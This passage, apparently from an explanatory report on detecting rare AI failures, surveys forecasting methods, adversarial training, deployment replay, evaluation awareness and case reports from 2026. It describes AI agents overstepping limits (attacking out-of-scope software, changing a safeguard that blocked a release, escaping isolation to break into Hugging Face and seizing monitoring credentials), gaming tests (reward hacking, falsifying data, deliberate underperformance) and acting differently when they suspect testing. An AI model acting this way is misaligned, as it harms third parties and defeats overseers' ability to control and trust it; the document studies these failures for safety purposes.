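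Finally, ACAS X has no motive to treat a simulated aircraft differently from a real one. Importance sampling corrects for how often a situation arises, but its estimate is valid only if the system responds the same way in the simulator as in reality. A general-purpose system could infer from a test full of dangerous situations that it was in a simulation. If it then behaved well only for the test, the test would record no failures, and the estimated risk would be zero.

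## Measuring and provoking rare failures in language models

A driving simulator can record how close a car came to another vehicle. With a language model, a developer can instead calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even if the model never gave it. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are small pieces of text. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a harmful answer gives that answer's probability.

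### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this property to predict failures that a small test would miss. They call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions, a few of them much riskier than anything in the test. The method estimates how risky the worst of those queries will be:

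1. Draw a random sample of queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each, either from the token probabilities or by asking the same query many times.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, this fraction is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
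4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these fractions.
5. Extend the line to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

The line has the equation

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where Q(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches, and the fit supplies a, which is negative, and b. The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at the high end. They give an informal reason to expect this distribution in language models, but the main support for it is the accuracy of their forecasts.

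Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.91. The line through these points has slope a = −3.32 and intercept b = −14.28. For 100,000 queries, ln(1/n) is −11.51, so Q(n) is −0.83 and the forecast probability is 0.1. With these numbers, the exponent of the forecast probability, written as a power of ten, halves with each tenfold increase in queries.

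| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in that number reaches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

If the developer asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would be about one in 9,000. If users then sent 100,000 queries of the same kind, the chance would be a little over one in three. Under the rule of three, a clean test would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 300 harmful answers to those 100,000 queries, so the forecast is much more informative.

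In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely each query was to make several Claude models give a particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their method, which fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries in each sample, was wrong by an average factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample was wrong by a factor of about 250. With samples of 1,000 queries, the main method's average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29.

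An error of that size is fairly small relative to the range of these probabilities, which spans many powers of ten. Underestimates matter most because they falsely reassure developers. The main method underestimated 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72%. The main method did better at predicting what fraction of queries would cross a threshold that no test query had crossed, with an average error of about six- or sevenfold.

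A second experiment tested behavior closer to the failures that worry researchers most. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave one Claude model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own files elsewhere. In cases where no test prompt had made the harmful option the likelier one, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. This advantage is small, and Jones and colleagues note that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in a more open-ended task.

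The forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the test. Forecasting further would mean extending the same line, and nobody has checked whether it holds for billions of queries. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest ones in use. Ashcraft and colleagues trained an agent that never shot the shopkeeper until it had the better bow. A similar agent might show no sign of danger in a thousand queries that never mention the bow.

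### Estimating risk from inside the model

Someone who could examine the network's calculations directly might not need a query that nearly makes it fail. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, proposes a way to do this in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The proposal assumes that developers have a second neural network that detects catastrophic actions. Together, the two networks form one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

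Developers normally test such a network by feeding it one input at a time and checking whether it outputs a 1. The centre would instead start with a mathematical description of a range of inputs and estimate, layer by layer, how the numbers inside the network are distributed. In the simplest version, each layer's distribution is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, which the averages of those numbers and the correlations between them fully describe. The last layer gives a probability of catastrophe, which could be above zero even if nobody has found an input that causes one.

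In the centre's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if an action scores too high in 20 directions at once. If the network features behind each direction are active on one input in 100, independently of one another, the chance that all 20 are active together is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But independence is a risky assumption, as it was for the safeguards that Butler and Finelli discussed. If the system decides to cause the catastrophe on one input in a million, and that decision activates all 20 features, the true risk is about one in a million.

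The centre hopes to detect this kind of difference. A system that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested will probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. Its chance of acting catastrophically in training would then be tiny, but far higher than that of a system with no intention of causing harm. An estimate could be wrong by many powers of ten and still distinguish the two. This is one of the few proposals that try to deal with a system that holds back during training.

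The Alignment Research Center does not know how to build the catastrophe detector, and a description fitted to the network's typical activity may leave out features that matter only in a catastrophe. In the center's experiments, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a particular token would be a very small language model's top choice, for tokens whose true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were better than random sampling. Neither method has yet been tested on harmful plans, which are much harder to define than a single token.

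### Adversarial training

Christiano's game between an agent and an adversary needs an adversary, human or machine, that can find failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used people as the adversary in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), a project of the non-profit Redwood Research. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was a language model describing someone being injured when it continued a piece of fiction. A second model, the classifier, read each continuation and rejected any that seemed to introduce an injury.

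Contractors then tried to write passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained the classifier on the ones it missed. A software tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements to the contractors.

A classifier with a strict threshold cut the share of continuations that described an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000, before the main adversarial training began. That was close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure, and adversarial training did not visibly improve on it. Adversarial training did make failures harder to find, raising the average time a contractor needed from 13 minutes to 26 with a tool's help, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

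Later that year, Ziegler and other members of the team gave a more critical account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. They had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed. But random sampling still found failures, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. They did not regard this as proof that adversarial training cannot work, because they might have made poor choices in the training.

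Developers now use AI systems to attack their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Its attacks include prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means their success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested the model on 1,810 attacks it had collected and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

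These gains are much larger than the injury project's, and the Gray Swan result suggests they carry over to attacks from other sources. But one success in about 480 attacks is still far from "not even once". The attacks are also meant to make the model obey a stranger, so they might never produce a situation in which the model causes harm for reasons of its own.

The Alignment Research Center warns that users may explore inputs the adversary never considered, and that a capable system may deliberately avoid failing when it suspects it is in training. Conversely, Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search can turn up failures too rare to ever occur in use. The number of failures an adversary finds is therefore a poor measure of how often people will encounter them.

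### Replaying real conversations

To estimate those rates, developers need situations that occur in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI obtained them from ChatGPT. The researchers removed identifying details from users' conversations with an existing model and cut each conversation off after a user's message. A new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for known kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model was released, the researchers ran the same checks on its replies to real users and compared the two sets of rates.

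The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates used to judge them. They compared the replay with a standard set of difficult prompts on the kinds of misbehaviour that both covered. Where a rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

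The replay was less impressive when compared with a simple baseline, the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Its estimates were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but were no better overall. Its advantage appeared mainly in the 11 cases where behaviour had changed, which are the cases where developers most need a warning. It was closer in eight of them.

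The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They trace the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that if the software had reproduced the service perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Users' conversations had changed by much less than the researchers thought would matter. This is good news for the method, because software is easier to fix than users' behaviour is to predict.

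Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a replay can reveal a failure nobody was looking for. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit by Williams and colleagues later found it in a simulated release of that model. But this is a single example, and the failure was fairly common. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

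They suggest a form of importance sampling for such cases. Even this method would miss a failure that depends on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use that ability.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones would be unsafe. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate them, with access to copies of the code and records of how the real tools had responded. A second model then tried to tell real work from simulated work. It mistook simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

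OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had set for earlier models. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's flagged tasks, a safeguard blocked it from releasing unreviewed code, so it changed the safeguard and tried again.

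These are the kind of near misses that optimists expect, and they appeared in simulation before the model's public release. The monitor never assigned its highest grade, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur in up to one task in 18,000, even if the monitor recognised every one.

### Agents in simulated workplaces and networks

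Testers can see more failures by building situations that tempt an agent to cause harm. OpenAI put its models in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It also commissioned tests from outside organisations. In one by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, an agent doing simulated research had the opportunity to falsify data.

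The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether agents would attack software outside the scope of their task. It reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The percentages in the last row of the table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The other rows come from OpenAI's system card.

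| Harmful behaviour in simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the task, in very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in simulated research (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
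| Completing an attack on out-of-scope software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These figures show that a newer model can be much safer on most tests and much more dangerous on another. A developer who had stopped after the tests in the first five rows could reasonably have thought the problem was shrinking. The figures don't predict how often the models cause harm in ordinary use, because the testers designed the situations to provoke harm and usually switched off some of the normal protections.

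The results differed most between the two hacking tests. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult or impossible problems and planted easier targets in the surrounding system, but Astra never attacked those targets. AISI also set difficult hacking problems, but it based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, but other language models simulated the internet and everything on it, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra completed an attack in more than a quarter of runs, while GPT-5.5, an older model, never did.

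Small changes to the situation had large effects. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the harmful behaviour appeared in only two of 500 runs. With vaguer instructions it was about 30 times as common, appearing in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to OpenAI's system card from earlier in September. That 12% is lower than the figure given above for AISI's test, and different versions of the test or ways of counting might explain the gap. A tester who had used only the clearer instructions could easily have treated the two runs as a curiosity, even though real users often give vague instructions.

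According to the system card, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before an attack, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Help Net Security reports that these replies were instructions to use its best judgement, and that Astra sometimes took them as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that they were probably automated. A person reading the requests could have stopped many of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were less dangerous but never asked for permission, so they gave less warning in this respect.

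According to AISI, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it. Still, the behaviour has appeared in other models and tests. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking evaluations by doing something prohibited or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. AISI has also reported such behaviour outside simulation, with unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge.

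Detecting rarer behaviour depends as much on the number of runs as on the design of the test. Apollo Research found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to reveal the behaviour. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo did not regard the low rate as substantial evidence that Astra was safe, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested.

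In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no cases, and AISI later found none when it put Astra through similar tests. Such sabotage would be more worrying than an overeager attempt to solve a hacking problem, because it could weaken the methods people use to correct later systems.

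These results apply only to the models tested, and OpenAI has already followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the new model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. That test measured ability, not willingness to cause harm, but a model with new abilities can fail in ways its predecessors could not. AISI built its supply-chain test from past incidents, and it calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

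## Whether behaviour in simulation carries over to reality

AISI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had recognised that its internet was simulated and acted differently as a result. A system's behaviour can also change outside a simulator for simpler reasons. The system may encounter an opportunity that the simulator lacked, or it may have learned something narrower from a correction than its designers intended.

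### Opportunities that the simulator lacks

Simulated roads and tyres differ from real ones, but an agent that works on computers can also often do more on a real network than on a simulated one. Suppose the disk-space agent has learned to take whichever available action frees the most space. In the simulator it can only compress logs and clear temporary files, so it behaves well in every episode. On the real network, its account happens to have access to other departments' machines, and wiping one of them frees more space than anything else. The agent follows the same rule in both places and isn't hiding anything, so another million episodes in the same simulator would not have revealed the problem.

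Designers can add an option to the simulator once they have thought of it, but this gets harder as agents become more capable, because an agent that programs well can create options nobody gave it.

### Organisms that played dead

A test can itself cause behaviour to differ between test and reality, as Ofria's digital organisms show. Ofria deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent in the test environment. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. Muehlhauser (2021) quotes the full story in *Treacherous turns in the wild*.

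Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they looked dead in the test and multiplied quickly everywhere else. The organisms that passed the test some of the time appeared only after he varied the inputs.

Shah was right that the organisms were not trying to deceive anybody, but the test still favoured those that behaved differently inside it. Suppose a million mutants can replicate faster than their parents, and one of them also happens to stop replicating when it receives the test inputs. The test deletes the other 999,999 and leaves that one to multiply. Developers who keep retraining or discarding models until one passes a fixed set of tests could likewise select models that behave differently when tested.

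The training method probably matters too. A reader of Muehlhauser's post cited a DeepMind experiment in which an agent had to behave well in simulation before it could act in reality. Black-box optimisation, which adjusts a whole policy according to its overall score, produced something like a treacherous turn. The researchers reported that Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, did not lead the agent to obscure its policy.

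Ofria noticed the problem because replication rates were rising in the main population, outside the test. He could fix it because nothing irreversible had happened there.

### How well language models recognise tests

In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a task that someone might have inserted an odd passage as a joke or to test its attention. Researchers have since measured evaluation awareness by asking models directly, reading their written reasoning and examining their internal activity.

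In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them directly. They showed models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, using up to five questions chosen to best bring out each model's ability. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model in each commercial family did best, so models released since then may well score higher.

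A score of 0.89 still allows many mistakes, but they help testers less the more selectively a model misbehaves. Suppose the ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width. A model that misbehaved in the half of real conversations that looked most real would also misbehave in about 4% of tests, and testers would soon notice. If it misbehaved only in the most real-looking 1%, it would do so in about one test in 40,000.

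Ratings of how realistic a conversation seems depend partly on who wrote it. In one comparison, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The effect persisted when Li and colleagues had the model under test rewrite the last few messages, a technique similar to OpenAI's replay of real conversations. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

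A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. In a follow-up published by OpenAI in March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced where this came from by examining an experimental part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During that run, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero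 on tests of ability, so the model had not begun to say this everywhere.

Other developers have seen similar increases. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that mentions of being in a test were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that such mentions were much more common in GPT-6 Astra's output than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning.

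A model may make fewer such remarks and still recognise tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer of them than its predecessor, but that Anthropic found other signs that it could often recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 in similar terms. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched the network's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests, and found them in about 29% of the records from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings.

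Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal activity with written answers in six open models. A simple measurement of this activity separated tests from real conversations in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet on 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had noticed the test. The internal measurement also barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

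Heidari and colleagues could follow the distinction through training in two of the models. It was present before the models were trained to act as assistants, which suggests that models learn what a test looks like partly from ordinary text.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, researchers change the model's awareness of being tested and compare how it behaves. They can alter the model's instructions or "steer" it by adding a pattern to its internal activity that strengthens or weakens the signal for being in a test.

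*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests both changing the instructions and steering on a model built for the purpose, which reveals its awareness of being evaluated through a marker in its output. The marker became more common when the model was told that it was being evaluated, and almost disappeared when it was told that it was not. Telling the model that it was in real use had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a model that is in use. Steering worked less well than changing the instructions, so when a steering experiment finds no change in behaviour, the steering may have been too weak.

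That caution applies to a steering experiment in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested left its measured self-preservation bias almost unchanged, while strengthening that awareness cut the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Without steering, the model seldom mentioned being in a test, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. Recognising a test could make this model look safer, but there was no sign that this had happened in the ordinary test.

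Awareness of being tested seems to have a real but mostly small effect on the behaviour of leading commercial models. The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved. When Anthropic inhibited it in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly and others barely changed, according to Mowshowitz. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grades appeared to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8, though it considered both trends worth watching. Even if the effect is modest on average, it could be large in rare situations, including the one in which the decisive failure would occur.

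*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines models from the o3 line and finds that even when a model reasons at length about a test, it usually considers many other things too. Researchers reading this reasoning could therefore rarely say with confidence that the model acted as it did because it recognised the test.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also be trying to give researchers what they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a small open model towards sycophancy, the tendency to please, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. This is only indirect evidence that models misbehave to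 please researchers. If they do, some of the failures that testers provoke would never happen in real use.

Some AI researchers have suggested making a system unsure whether reality is a simulation. Developers would repeatedly release it from one simulation into a larger one, so that it might still suspect a test when it reached the real world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a highly capable system would not be fooled, because only reality is large and detailed enough to explain how the system came to exist. The system could also test this by making a very clever trade on the stock market and watching the response, since nobody could easily fake a billion intelligent trades in reply.

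Current models are some way from this. A model that tried to tell OpenAI's simulated programming tasks from real ones did no better than guessing. But simulating a programming task takes only some files and tools, while simulating an opportunity to take power from a whole society would require imitating much of that society. The argument is therefore strongest for decisive failures, which are also the ones developers can't test in reality.

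### What a correction teaches

A penalty marks one action in one situation as bad without giving the reason. If developers penalise a model for falsifying a log, it could learn not to falsify any records, not to falsify that kind of log, or not to falsify logs where a grader might notice. All three lessons produce the same good behaviour in the developers' tests.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the last of these lessons in o3. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen when the scoring or oversight is not part of the task's own story. They compared the model near the end of its ability training with the version that OpenAI released, which had also gone through alignment training. In a simulated task that pushed the model to falsify a log, falsification fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya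 could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing its metagaming down.

Alignment training nearly eliminated one kind of dishonesty but did not stop a related kind from becoming more common. In another task, the model learned that a high score on a test would have unwelcome consequences, such as developers removing some of its abilities. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs before alignment training and 10.8% after, while metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

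GPT-6 Astra was similarly inconsistent across tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Yet in AISI's test it attacked out-of-scope software more often than its predecessors. Whatever taught Astra to stay within its task worked on one simulated network but not reliably on another. A few days after publication, OpenAI added to its system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

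Learning one kind of bad behaviour in training can also lead to others. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) links this kind of cheating to other kinds of misbehaviour. One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes how the training instructions describe the cheating. If the instructions ask for it, the model may learn that it was following an instruction and behave better once the instruction is gone.

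This remedy may not remove the misbehaviour completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misbehaviour that returns only when a situation contains a particular cue. A developer whose tests never included the cue would think the problem was solved. However, reward hacking does not always spread into wider misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 during its ability training and found no misbehaviour, though successful reward hacking was very rare in that training, so there was less to spread.

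In the best-known experiment on removing hidden behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the behaviour by reinforcement learning without the trigger, which largely failed. This is not very surprising in hindsight, because the models behaved well throughout that training, so it contained few examples of the behaviour it was supposed to remove.

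Later work suggests that hidden behaviour is easier to remove when training covers the situation that triggers it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a model to do badly on programming problems that contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 20% of the test cases on those problems and about 65% on others. Reinforcement learning that included the sign did not fix the most strongly trained version, but about 100 steps of training it to imitate good answers from a smaller model did. In a similar experiment on biology questions, ten steps were enough.

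These results are encouraging, but Jang and colleagues were restoring an ability that the model had hidden, which may be easier than removing a harmful tendency. They also knew the trigger because they had planted it.

### When training has nothing to correct

Reinforcement learning failed in that experiment because it works only on what a model tries. A common method has the model answer the same question several times, compares the answers' scores and reinforces those that scored above average. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the model never attempts a harmful action in training, training never penalises that action.

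It is usually harmless when a model never attempts an action in training, because most such models have no tendency to take it. But a model might avoid an action to influence its own training, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their experiments concern models that hide abilities, but training would also fail to correct a harmful tendency that a model showed only outside training.

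When Jang and colleagues only instructed a model to underperform, reinforcement learning restored its full performance within 100 steps. A version they had trained to underperform kept underperforming for more than 500 steps. Other AI systems could reliably detect models trained this way, even from their final answers alone, partly because the models reasoned openly about underperforming. A subtler model might be harder to detect.

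They also looked for this behaviour in leading models that had not been trained to show it. Models told only that they were in training mostly answered honestly, or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. When the instructions also explained how to underperform and why it might serve the model's interests, some models did so, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points.

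In a more realistic version, 12 models found the information in files while they worked. An AI judge classified about 18% of runs as exploration hacking when the files held the least information, and 23% when they held the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not hack exploration spontaneously, and that many reason about their training without acting on it. The 18% rate casts some doubt on that conclusion, although the models could learn from even the sparsest files that they were in training. These were single tests with no training afterwards, so they do not show whether any model would have kept up the behaviour long enough to affect what it learned.

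Developers can work around this problem by supplying the missing attempts themselves. The disk-space agent's designers could write an episode in which an agent tries to use an administrator's password, then train their own agent to choose a safe alternative at that point. Their agent could then learn to avoid the action without first trying it, provided the designers had thought to include it.

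## Case reports of harmful actions in training, testing and use

A documented case proves that a harmful action can happen, even if every earlier test missed it. It does not show how common the action is, because that depends on how many other runs passed without it and how many similar cases nobody noticed. If an action has probability p in each of N runs, and people notice it with probability d when it happens, they will find about N × p × d cases. Six known cases could therefore be all that occurred, if d is 1, or six of about 600, if d is 0.01.

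In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents being tested had broken into real organisations' computers. Their reports are detailed enough to show which of the four conditions held.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

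OpenAI invited staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and of Redwood Research to examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

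Similar behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research systems long before the attack:

- **8 May:** An agent in training needed files it could not reach. It tried to get onto the internet and failed.
- **26 May:** Agents in research runs reached the internet and used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around this time, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and the internet.
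- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had knocked out a shared server, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

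This is the strongest real case supporting the optimistic claim. The dangerous situation arose in training, and agents attempted the dangerous kind of action two months before such an action did serious harm. The attempt of 8 May was a near miss, and people could have taken the small intrusion of 26 May as a warning of a larger one. But they did not recognise how serious the early attempts were, and the repair of 5 July closed some routes without changing the agents' tendency to look for others.

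Training had also rewarded related behaviour. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI later searched the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. In one of those runs, attempts to probe systems outside the task also increased. More training made the problem worse, as it had with the disk-space agent's faulty scorer.

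The situation that provoked the attack was not rare either. The testers had unintentionally put many agents in a position where they could succeed only by cheating. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI was slow to discover the attack. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI, as a customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about a different problem, which was that agents were taking control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have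 taken much longer to learn that they were responsible.

The takeover inside OpenAI was more like a decisive failure than the attack on Hugging Face was. Within three hours of the alert, agents had obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that raised it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, saying OpenAI lost control of a big part of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI regained control within days. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, stopped the test and began rebuilding the affected systems.

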